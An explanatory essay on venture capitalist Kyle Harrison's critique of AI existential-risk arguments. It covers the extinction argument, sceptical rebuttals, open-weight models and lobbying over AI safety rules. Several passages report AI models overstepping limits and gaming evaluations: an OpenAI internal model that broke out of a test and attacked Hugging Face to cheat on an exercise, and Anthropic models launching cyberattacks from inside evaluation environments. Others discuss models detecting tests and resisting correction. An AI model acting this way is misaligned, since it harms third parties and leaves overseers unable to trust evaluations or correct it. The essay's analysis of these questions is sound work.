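# Kyle Harrison's critique of AI doomer arguments and existential-risk advocacy

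## Who Kyle Harrison is and what he has written about AI risk

Kyle Harrison is a general partner at the venture capital firm Contrary, the founder of its research arm, Contrary Research, and the author of Investing 101, a weekly newsletter about technology investing. Between 2023 and 2025 he published one long joint report and a few short essays that criticise the companies and people who warn of an AI catastrophe. He argues that these warnings benefit the largest AI companies, that the effective altruism movement has made AI laboratories secretive and unstable, and that people should worry instead about a few firms controlling the technology.

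Harrison came to the subject as an investor. He began at TCV, then moved to Coatue, Index Ventures and Contrary, according to *Why 75% of Active Investors Will Disappear in the Next Few Years* (2022), an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC. Contrary's *Welcoming Kyle Harrison* puts his time in those earlier jobs at about seven years, mostly with well-established companies. Contrary brought him in to co-found its later-stage practice. He started Contrary Research in 2022, according to Arena Magazine's *Kyle Harrison*. Several companies he and Contrary have backed build AI products.

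Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics use "doomer" for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Harrison hardly uses the word. It appears once in his pieces for Contrary Research, as "AI doomerism", in a sentence that paraphrases other critics.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that seeks to do the most good with the resources available, and its donors are a large source of money for work on AI risk. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, formed partly in opposition to EA and wants people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as they can. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names AI safety and EA as e/acc's chief adversaries, and describes the movement as more certain of what it opposes than of what it wants. E/acc has caught the attention of technology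 figures including the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup programme Y Combinator.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Harrison usually says "open source", and he uses the term loosely. In 2023 he and his co-authors applied it to Meta's LLaMA, although Meta's licence at the time barred commercial use. Incumbents are companies established in a market, here the leading AI laboratories and the cloud companies that fund them. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

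### The texts

The joint report, *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023), is by far the longest of them. It follows OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from its founding in 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish, to March 2023, when it announced GPT-4 and withheld the model's size, hardware and training data. It then covers Stability AI, which championed open models and overstated its part in building one; Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded; and EleutherAI, a research group that began on the chat service Discord. The later chapters discuss concentrated power, censorship and the ownership of training data, and the report ends with proposals for models that anyone can inspect and run on cheap machines.

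Harrison's shorter pieces respond to the week's news. He wrote Contrary Research's *From Open Internet to Closed AI* (2023) the week of President Biden's executive order on AI and Britain's AI Safety Summit. It compares that moment with the 1990s, when internet providers and media companies lobbied for control of the internet and mostly lost. Two weeks later, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Harrison wrote a short account for Contrary's readers, *The Weekend OpenAI Almost Broke* (2023), and a much angrier one, *The Leaders of Movements*, for subscribers to his newsletter, Investing 101. *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* (2025), written fifteen months later, was prompted by Vice President JD Vance, who had told the Paris AI Action Summit to be suspicious of incumbents that ask for safety rules.

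| Text | Date | Form | Whom it answers | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Openness of AI* | 14 July 2023 | Long report with three co-authors | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and its backers | Companies cite safety when they close off their models, but competition is often the stronger motive, and closure concentrates power |
| *From Open Internet to Closed AI* | 4 November 2023 | Short essay for Contrary Research | Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Established companies lobby for AI regulation to pull up the ladder behind them |
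| *The Weekend OpenAI Almost Broke* | 18 November 2023 | Short essay for Contrary Research | Mainly Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | OpenAI's push for speed and profit clashed with Sutskever's fears, though the cause of the firing is unclear |
| *The Leaders of Movements* | November 2023, the day after the firing | Newsletter essay | Sutskever, OpenAI's board, EA | The firing was a battle between EA and e/acc, and EA won it |
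| *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* | 15 February 2025 | Short essay for Contrary Research | OpenAI, Altman, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Much talk of AI safety is an attempt to shield incumbents from competition |

Harrison's writing on AI risk is a small body of work. Contrary Research lists a reading time of 53 minutes for the joint report and nine minutes in total for its three short essays in the table. Another short essay, *The Canonical OpenAI* (Harrison, 2025), adds nothing on risk. In it, Harrison introduces a company profile of almost 35,000 words and suggests that OpenAI may be the most important startup in the world. He mentions its multi-billion-dollar deals with Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business without judging them, although ties of this sort had worried him and his co-authors in 2023.

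Harrison has also discussed the subject in interviews. *The Centralization of Power in AI* (October 2023), an interview of about an hour on MLOps Community's podcast for machine-learning engineers, covers the joint report, the concentration of power and the case for open models. One of its last chapters is titled "Both AI hype and skepticism are foolish". Sourcery's *Kyle Harrison, GP at Contrary on Techno Optimism, Talent Vortexes* is about optimism and how stories shape what people believe, a favourite theme of his, and AI risk is at most in the background.

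### Whom he argues with

OpenAI appears in all of these texts. So do Altman and Sutskever in connection with it, along with Microsoft, its main investor, and Google and Amazon, which also sell the computing power that AI companies need. Anthropic appears both as a company and through Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, two backers with strong ties to EA who led its first two large funding rounds.

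Harrison says much less about the people who developed the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Roughly, they argue that developers may build systems far more capable than humans, that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably want what their makers intend, and that a system with other aims could resist attempts to stop it. Two of the best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each appears once in the joint report. Harrison and his co-authors quote a Wall Street Journal column in which Peggy Noonan quotes Yudkowsky's article in Time, but the passage is about the boast by Microsoft's chief executive that he had made Google dance. They mention Bostrom for coining "infohazard", a term for true information whose spread could cause harm. They neither describe nor rebut either man's reasons for fearing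 AI.

In his Contrary essay on the firing, Harrison quotes an interview in which Sutskever predicts systems much smarter than people and beyond their understanding. Sutskever concludes that such systems must come to feel towards humans as parents feel towards babies. Anyone who wanted to dispute the extinction argument could start by asking whether those premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. Harrison instead presents the passage as a sign of Sutskever's anxiety and returns to the quarrel at OpenAI.

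The joint report does treat some nearer-term dangers of AI as serious, and lists misinformation, bias, the use of copyrighted work and the loss of private data. The list also includes neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's worry that fake pictures and text will leave ordinary people unable to tell what is true.

Nobody appears to have answered Harrison by name, but critics have often answered better-known people who make the same arguments. Some of their objections therefore apply only loosely to his version. For instance, rebutting the claim that AI risk is pure invention does not rebut Harrison, who does not go that far in the essays he signed alone.

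### Whose claim is it?

Much of the joint report consists of quotations linked by a few sentences, so a careless reader could easily credit Harrison with the opinions of people he quotes. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, calls AI systems "glorified auto-completes". Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, says big companies profit from public anxiety. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology journalism, sorts people who raise the alarm into categories such as "Panic-as-a-Business".

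Harrison and his co-authors do not adopt all of the views in these quotations. They never call the models auto-completes in their own sentences. They describe abilities that emerge as models grow, and they expect the technology to spread so fast that it could change how people use language, which is hard to reconcile with Delangue's description. They do share his worry about concentrated power, and they add that a dominant system is a single point of failure, whose leaks and biases reach everyone who depends on it.

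Harrison also had three co-authors on the report, which does not identify who wrote which passage. Andriy Mulyar and Brandon Duderstadt founded Nomic, an AI company in which Contrary holds a stake, and Alex Liu was a software engineer with a fellowship at Contrary Research. Harrison presumably stands behind the whole report, since he announced it in Investing 101's *The Openness of AI* as something he had worked on for a long time. Still, its wording shows what four people were willing to sign, and is a weaker guide to how Harrison would have put a point himself.

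The harshest lines in Harrison's solo essay *From Open Internet to Closed AI*, about companies that sound the alarm over "imagined harms" and carry on building, come from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Harrison, writing for Contrary Research, himself accuses those companies of knowing that regulation would hurt smaller rivals, but he ends without saying which side will win. In a blunter essay from February 2025, he quotes Vance with approval and calls much of the safety talk "bluster" that protects incumbents. The joint report concedes that Anthropic "likely has good intentions", but in the 2025 essay he makes no such concession to anyone.

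### The essays and the newsletter

Altman's firing allows an unusually direct comparison of Harrison's two outlets, because he wrote about it in both within a day. For Contrary, he advised readers to wait out the speculation and said the cause was not yet clear. In the newsletter, he said the dispute was clearly between EA and e/acc, called the board members "a bunch of randos", and said EA had blown up the most important technology company in decades. The newsletter includes a few more details from press reports, such as Altman's plans for chips and a phone and Sutskever's shrinking role. None of them establishes why the board acted, so his greater confidence there seems to come from the format.

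In *Having a Conversation With Yourself* (2024), a year-end collection of excerpts published in Investing 101, Harrison says that he had not missed a week in three years, refers to his Saturday-morning "panic writing", and says he writes mainly to find out what he thinks. So an essay he wrote the morning after a boardroom coup is probably best read as a first reaction, and the Contrary piece deserves more weight where the two conflict.

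Even in the newsletter, he is often less certain than *The Leaders of Movements* suggests. In that essay, he concedes that e/acc is a crusade too. In one excerpt in Investing 101's *Having a Conversation With Yourself* (2023), he names AI safety, misinformation and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) as open questions, and asks who knows how they will play out. In another, he insists that technological progress is good and that its moral dilemmas "shouldn't just be swept under the rug".

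The 2024 collection includes an excerpt from Harrison's essay "The Tail That Wags The Dog", in which he sees merits in both open and closed AI. He complains that people in the debate have financial and professional reasons for their positions, which readers on Twitter may never notice. That complaint applies to venture capitalists too, and he does not say they are exempt.

He still publishes the newsletter, but mainly about other subjects. Reletter's *Investing 101*, a directory entry from mid-2026, lists five recent issues on topics such as the defence company Anduril and how investors form their beliefs. None of the titles suggests an issue about AI risk. The February 2025 essay appears to be his latest sustained argument on the subject.

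## How he describes the fear of AI catastrophe, and the danger he puts in its place

Harrison and his co-authors present the fear of AI catastrophe as a product of hype and secrecy, largely in other people's words, and give most of their own attention to the danger of concentrated power. They do this instead of challenging the three premises behind the argument that AI could cause human extinction, although refuting any one of them would be enough to defeat it.

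### The extinction argument

Proponents start from the expectation that developers will build artificial superintelligence. *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines this as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every activity of strategic importance, including science, business and war. MIRI would not be surprised if such a system arrived within two to five years, and would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

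The next premise concerns training, in which developers use gradient descent rather than writing a model's goals into it. In gradient descent, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs score better on some measure. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compare this with evolution. It would have been hard to predict that natural selection would produce people who enjoy ice cream, or peacocks with huge tails. They think the preferences of a mature AI will be just as hard to predict and very unlikely to match ours. MIRI argues that such an AI would also act on its preferences, because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal.

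The last part of the argument is about correcting faults. Engineers can test a weak system, find its faults and retrain it, but a fault in the goals of a system strong enough to resist them and kill everyone is fatal. They therefore have to develop their methods on weak systems, and those methods have to work the first time on a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect of whatever the AI is trying to do, which doesn't require it to hate anyone. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

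Harrison addresses these premises only in passing in his texts. When discussing AI's abilities, he and his colleagues review research showing that models improve predictably with size, and give reasons growth might slow, such as an estimate that developers could run out of public training data around 2024. They conclude that small open models can compete with large closed ones, but never say that AI will stop short of human ability.

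They explain how companies use human ratings to shape a model's answers, and how Anthropic has its models criticise and revise their own answers against written principles. They object that the raters' biases end up in the model. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's worry, since it assumes that training does pass on the trainers' values.

They say almost nothing about correction. They mention AutoGPT, a 2023 program that chained together calls to GPT-4 to pursue a user's goal, and list "self-improvement" among its achievements. Anyone persuaded by the extinction argument would find that the most alarming phrase in the chapter. They come closest to discussing catastrophe when they remark that competition among closed companies raises "the potential for mutually assured destruction", but they don't develop the point.

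Harrison explains the fear even less in his solo essays. In his November 2023 essay for Contrary Research, he mentions misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs as fears that people consider legitimate, and cites critics who want attention on "real risks". In the Investing 101 essay on Altman's firing, he calls AI safety a crusade and says Sutskever "inhaled his own hype". He also quotes Weiss-Blatt on a talk by Sutskever that had AI professionals leaving the room swearing, but gives very little explanation of why it frightened them.

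### Fear as a product of hype

Harrison and colleagues give the hype account most fully by quoting at length from a conference conversation in which Clément Delangue of Hugging Face says the main risk from AI today is concentration of power. He argues that because companies build their models behind closed doors, the public hears a story detached from reality, in which "glorified auto-completes" are about to take over and destroy the world. He adds that the threat from artificial general intelligence (AGI) "might never happen", and that talking about it distracts from bias, misinformation and control of power.

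Amjad Masad of Replit, in which Contrary has invested, says that big companies are "the beneficiaries of the anxiety". His example is a Microsoft Research paper on an early version of GPT-4. He says Microsoft's researchers first described the model as "first contact with artificial general intelligence", then toned this down to "sparks of AGI". Masad thinks Microsoft was using research as marketing, and that people who already feared AGI took the marketing as a matter of life or death. Harrison and his co-authors also quote Britt Paris, who studies disinformation at Rutgers University. She said OpenAI seemed to be trying to "capitalize off of panic around AI" when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019, saying it was too dangerous.

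Even if Masad is entirely right about Microsoft, that isn't evidence against any of the three premises. Yudkowsky was making his argument long before companies had chatbots to sell, so marketing can explain why the fear spread but hardly where it came from. Delangue's remark about auto-completes, by contrast, is a claim about what the systems can do, so evidence can count against it. His "might never happen" is compatible with either a 5% or a 50% chance of disaster.

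The authors then reproduce Weiss-Blatt's "Taxonomy of AI Panic Facilitators", which accompanied a chart she made with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face. Weiss-Blatt sums up each group in a mock quotation:

- Panic-as-a-Business: people who say a godlike AI will kill everyone, so everyone must listen to them.
- AI Panic Marketing: companies that say they are building a godlike AI which could become a monster, unless investors pay them to tame it.
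- Concerned Experts: people who believe less strongly in extinction but want to raise the alarm about all the potential harms.
- AI Ethics: people who say that panic about extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

A scheme like this can help readers separate companies that sell AI from campaigners who sell warnings, and ask what each speaker gains, but it cannot show that a warning is false. Part of the argument is also built into the categories. They leave out anyone who thinks extinction is likely, runs no AI company and earns nothing from saying so, because the only experts included are those who "don't believe X-risk as strongly". The descriptions are Weiss-Blatt's own caricatures, and the people she has in mind would presumably word their views differently.

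Her other writing is more personal. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* uses Altman as the example of panic as marketing, and Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris as the leading examples of panic as a business. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complains that a documentary put Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, beside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Harrison and his co-authors do not follow her in this, or at least not consistently. A few pages before the taxonomy, they cite Yudkowsky, via Peggy Noonan's column, to criticize Microsoft's recklessness.

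### What models did in 2026

The hype account still has defenders. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings belong to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). By then, however, there was good evidence for some of that power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht recounts how OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of a test without instruction and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, Delangue's company, to cheat on a cybersecurity exercise. It is hard to describe a model that did this as an auto-complete.

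Leicht also reports that Anthropic's best models launched cyberattacks from inside the testing environments of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. He treats such cases as small failures that keep happening while larger risks get closer.

These incidents are evidence against expecting a capable model to keep to what its makers intended, but they are far from a plan to exterminate humanity. By Leicht's account, OpenAI's model attacked a company because it was trying to do well in an exercise. That does not justify the attack, but it hardly suggests the model had an ambition of its own.

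The incidents also came from organisations that take safety more seriously than most. Leicht says this is because only they currently have models above a certain threshold of danger, and he expects less careful developers to get such models in time. If he is right, such incidents come with more capable models, and good intentions have not been enough to prevent them. That is hard to reconcile with Delangue's account, in which the danger is largely a misunderstanding.

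### A sceptic who answers the premises

Readers who want a sceptical case that engages with the argument itself have to look elsewhere. One of the best known is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. The founders accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they want a theory that makes testable predictions about present systems, and they say the book has none. They argue that dismissing a model's friendly behaviour because it may be pretending is like suspecting a colleague who brings biscuits to the office of being a poisoner.

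Barnett and his co-authors attack the comparison with evolution in more detail. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than an animal's brain and nothing the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network directly, and they think it resembles human learning much more than it resembles evolution. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. They also argue that faults in AI systems can be corrected, because there is no sharp line between weak systems and strong ones. Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and they say AI systems will spend time in that middle range, where people can observe faults and fix them. They think this is how developers made models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

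In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies to Barnett and his co-authors almost paragraph by paragraph. S.K. writes that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so the absence of attempts is weak evidence of what a stronger one would do. S.K. adds that models can probably detect when they are being tested. Barnett and his co-authors had said that the antisemitic outbursts of xAI's chatbot Grok were human behaviour, since Hitler was human. S.K. answers that an employee produced them unintentionally with a small change to Grok's instructions, and that human drives are not very reassuring if they include the ones that led to Nazism.

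S.K.'s reply on gradual correction is weaker. It relies on *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which researchers fail to notice that an intermediate model has gone wrong because they cannot read its reasoning. A story can show that such a failure is possible, but Barnett and colleagues asked for evidence that it is likely.

The events of 2026 support both sides. Barnett and his co-authors had expected the kind of trouble already seen in existing systems, such as models gaming their tests, and hacking a company to cheat on an exercise fits that well. People also noticed the attack, and according to Leicht two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on evaluating what had gone wrong, as one would hope if developers can improve safety by trial and error. But if S.K. is right that models can tell when someone is testing them, a clean result after the repairs may only show that the models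 behave well during tests, and it will be hard to know whether that is the case.

### Concentrated power

Harrison and colleagues worry that leaks and biases can spread from a single dominant system, and that only a few people decide what such a system should answer. They quote Martin Laprise, an AI company founder, who imagines people handing part of their thinking to a model "heavily aligned by a really small group of curators". As an example of how large companies respond to criticism, they cite Google, which they say fired Timnit Gebru after she defended a paper on the drawbacks of large language models.

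They then turn to censorship, drawing on the hypothesis that a language influences how its speakers think. They also quote Wittgenstein and make a comparison with Orwell's Newspeak. They argue that a company that controls a widely used model could filter what people read and, over time, the words people think with, though they admit that this last possibility is "likely a ways off". The argument doesn't really need it, because leaving out facts would be enough for a censor, and Microsoft already knows how to put a product in front of hundreds of millions of people.

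Their remedy is openness. They want developers to publish training data as well as code, and to build models that run without an internet connection. They also want a democratic process to decide what models may say. But their request for a "universal compromise" on controls is in tension with their claim that different constituencies deserve different models. Anyone who can download and modify a model can also ignore the compromise.

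In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) makes a version of this case that responds more directly to the extinction argument. He supposes that AI does become powerful enough to threaten everyone. He argues that people with full access to the models would then have an enormous advantage over those who can use only a restricted service, and could widen the gap by using their models to build better ones. Others would try to steal the models, which are only numbers and easy to copy. On this argument, the more powerful people think AI will be, the more they should fear restricting full access to a few companies.

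Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI was still testing internally, so development and use are less separate than he supposed.

A company can use AI to dominate others only if the AI does what the company wants, and proponents of the extinction argument hold that a sufficiently capable AI will not. If training can make such an AI obey, the important question is who controls it, and Harrison has picked the right danger. If training fails, nobody controls the AI, so distributing copies of it gives no one power. A person could consistently fear both dangers, expecting domination by companies first and loss of control later. But ranking one above the other, as Delangue does, requires a view on whether training works, and Harrison does not give one in his texts.

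They also focus on companies, and the joint report describes regulation as both a possible counterweight and a barrier to newcomers. Leicht thinks governments are now a more likely route to concentrated power. He describes American officials delaying releases and putting export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which took it off the market for a time. He also warns that a state with the best AI could keep its lead by using it to monitor chips and rival developers. He expects this to happen because the security risks are real, and he wants outside evaluators and Congress to hold some of the authority.

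### Should anyone be able to download the weights?

The main objection to openness as a remedy is that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how they use it. They can also retrain it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that a developer may teach a model to refuse to hack, but anybody can download it and train it to hack. Leicht likewise argues that the filters that persuaded American officials to allow Fable 5 back cannot protect an open model, because users can remove them.

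This objection holds even if AI has no goals of its own. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people miss this because they find a rogue AI implausible and so dismiss existential risk. A perfectly obedient model that could help design a pathogen would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and open release would make it available to everyone.

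Howard replies that most people are not malicious. If everyone has the best models, experts in computer security and biological weapons can study them freely and use them to find weaknesses first. Open software has worked this way for decades. Harrison and his co-authors also quote Ben Schmidt of Nomic, who says outsiders cannot tell where GPT-4 is safe to use unless they know what it was trained on. The argument for openness seems right for bias and ordinary bugs. It is less persuasive for pathogens, because defenders may need years to develop a countermeasure, an attacker needs to succeed only once, and nobody can force a criminal to install the corrected version of a model.

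Not everyone who fears extinction from AI wants to ban open weights. Astral Codex Ten, whose author shares that fear, is neutral and reports that most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which Harrison criticises, signed a 2026 letter in favour of open weights. The blog's author expects criminals to misuse open models, but he also expects governments to act after the first serious incidents, which would probably be small. Most bioterrorists, for instance, have been incompetent, and the median attack in Wikipedia's list of those outside state programmes killed no one. He concedes that AI might improve so quickly that no small attack comes before a large one.

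His optimism also depends on closed models staying ahead of open ones, which would give their developers time to warn everyone and prepare. He puts the lead at about six months, says it has stayed there for several years, and expects it to last.

The public can download models about as good as the best closed models of six months earlier. That leaves little time to prepare for a new kind of attack, but it is good news for anyone worried about concentrated power. The six-month figure doesn't cover models that laboratories keep to themselves, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

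## The argument that safety warnings protect large AI companies

Harrison's main suspicion is that the companies warning about AI use the warnings to keep competitors out. He makes the case in pieces, in three texts published over nineteen months, and never sets it out in full. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Incumbents gain from safety rules, because complying costs them little for their size and costs small rivals a great deal.
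2. Companies take whatever position serves their financial interests.
3. The leading AI laboratories warn of danger and ask governments for safety rules.
4. Competition is therefore the best explanation of their warnings, and people should distrust the rules they ask for.

It is reasonable to think that rules often favour large firms, though much depends on how legislators write them. The claim that the leading laboratories want rules was fair in 2023 but describes their position poorly in 2026. Even if all of the argument's premises were true, the danger that the warnings describe could still be real.

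### How he builds the case

Harrison's most direct evidence is a March 2023 interview in which Sutskever discussed OpenAI's secrecy over GPT-4. Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", and that he expected this to change. Harrison and colleagues take the remark as confirmation that companies cite safety when they mean market share. They seem to be right about GPT-4, since Sutskever himself ranked competition above safety. But he did so openly, and OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 had already listed competition before safety among its reasons. The summary at the top of the joint report also includes only the commercial half of his answer.

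In his November 2023 essay for Contrary Research, Harrison compares lobbying over AI with lobbying over the internet in the 1990s, when the number of internet users grew from 2 million to 414 million. He writes that AT&T and Verizon lobbied to become toll booths, Disney and Time Warner wanted stricter copyright, and AOL wanted rules that suited its walled garden. He says these companies largely failed, but that this time the establishment is pulling ahead.

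The history supports his argument less well than he suggests. In 1998 Congress gave copyright owners both the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and longer copyright terms, and the large internet protests against copyright bills came in 2012. Net neutrality, which he credits with restraining internet providers, is itself a regulation, so his own example includes a rule that kept a market open. Federal regulators adopted binding net neutrality rules only in 2010.

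He then quotes Ben Thompson, who reasons that if regulation locks in incumbents, it is notable that "the early AI winners seem the most invested in generating alarm". Thompson adds that their concern is evidently not great enough to make them stop work. The usual reply is that a company can think the technology is dangerous and also think that stopping alone would leave its development to less careful rivals. That belief is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, but it is coherent, so continuing to build is only weak evidence of insincerity.

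By February 2025 Harrison was applying a general principle from the investor Charlie Munger: "show me the incentives and I'll show you the outcome". Vance had just told the Paris summit that when an incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Harrison goes further and says that each large company's stance on safety can be traced to its finances. He argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft favour closed models because they sell computing power and have put billions into closed laboratories, while Meta gives its Llama models away because it wants better AI inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook.

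He is convincing about Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors much the same in 2023. His argument is weaker for the cloud companies, because they also earn money when customers rent their machines to run open models. Google publishes its own open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2026 letter supporting open weights.

Harrison ends with DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose open model cut the market value of companies such as Nvidia by hundreds of billions of dollars in January 2025. Days later, in a Reddit Q&A, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new strategy was not the top priority. Harrison calls this a shocking admission and concludes that a company's incentives outlast its values under pressure. OpenAI released an open model that August, but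 it was weaker than GPT-5, released two days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

Competition explains this sequence well, but so does a sincere worry about misuse, because OpenAI protects nobody by withholding a strong model once anyone can download a similar one from DeepSeek.

### From motive to truth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears an AI company warn about it. If Harrison is right about incentives, the company would have warned anyway. Say the chance of a warning is 90% if the danger is real and also 90% if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of danger is

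0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.10

The warning is no evidence either way, so the listener should keep their earlier estimate of 10%. That estimate should fall only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, and the incentive argument doesn't imply that.

A company with a few scruples might warn 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it is not. The same calculation then puts the probability of danger at about 14%, so even a biased source's warning can provide some evidence. Someone who could lose their career by speaking might warn 30% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. Their warning would raise the listener's estimate to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a rare warning from someone with nothing to gain from it can be stronger evidence than constant warnings from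 a company.

In September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). All of these companies except Anthropic opposed the bill. They employ many thousands of people, so 120 self-selected supporters are modest evidence, but their employers' lobbying interests do not explain their support.

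Some organisations that warn of extinction also criticise the laboratories. MIRI wants to stop them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, has asked for less. Its one-sentence 2023 statement, which Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But in November 2026 the Center organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

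Some of the signers are accelerationists, so the list is a poor guide to what people who fear extinction think. But the organisers share Thompson's complaint that Anthropic has not stopped work. He concludes that the harms are imagined, while they conclude that the company should behave differently. Harrison's argument is about companies and does not apply to people like the organisers.

### Who has asked for rules

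In 2023 Harrison had good grounds for his account of the AI labs. OpenAI suggested licences for highly capable models and an international body to inspect them, and Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs. Even then, as Harrison and colleagues note, OpenAI was lobbying in Europe for weaker rules. They also mention $94 million of lobbying in the first quarter of that year, but that total includes many other companies, universities and trade associations, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI.

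President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Microsoft welcomed the order, but investors and founders from Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Replit and elsewhere wrote to Biden to say they feared a few companies would monopolise AI. These reactions fit Harrison's account, although big technology firms also "cried foul" about having to report their test results, according to AI Frontiers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than a month before Harrison asked whom safety regulation protects.

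SB 1047 fits this argument much less well. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them and guard against catastrophic harm. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, whose author wanted the bill to pass, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after giving feedback on an earlier version. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also lists the Center for AI Safety as a supporter and Nancy Pelosi as an opponent.

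Opponents of SB 1047 warned that compliance costs could "kneecap startups", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). This is also awkward for Harrison, because some of the world's largest companies were siding with an argument very like his in order to stop a safety law. Trade and policy groups objected in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that a law confined to the biggest models would give people a false sense of security about small ones.

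A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI did not, and asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had already joined certain federal or European arrangements.

The dispute has since moved into elections, where two networks of super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit) account for most of the spending. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, NOTUS reports. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of researcher Molly White's spending tracker. Its rival, Public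 First, supports stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Meta also has its own super PACs, which Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists alongside the two networks.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future accounted for $37.6 million of this. Public First had spent $23.3 million by October (Citation Needed, *Public First*). Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

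Opponents of stricter rules have therefore spent more on elections, though not necessarily more on politics as a whole. Public First's parent organisation said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) brought its total donations to that organisation to $40 million, on condition that none of the money be used to influence elections.

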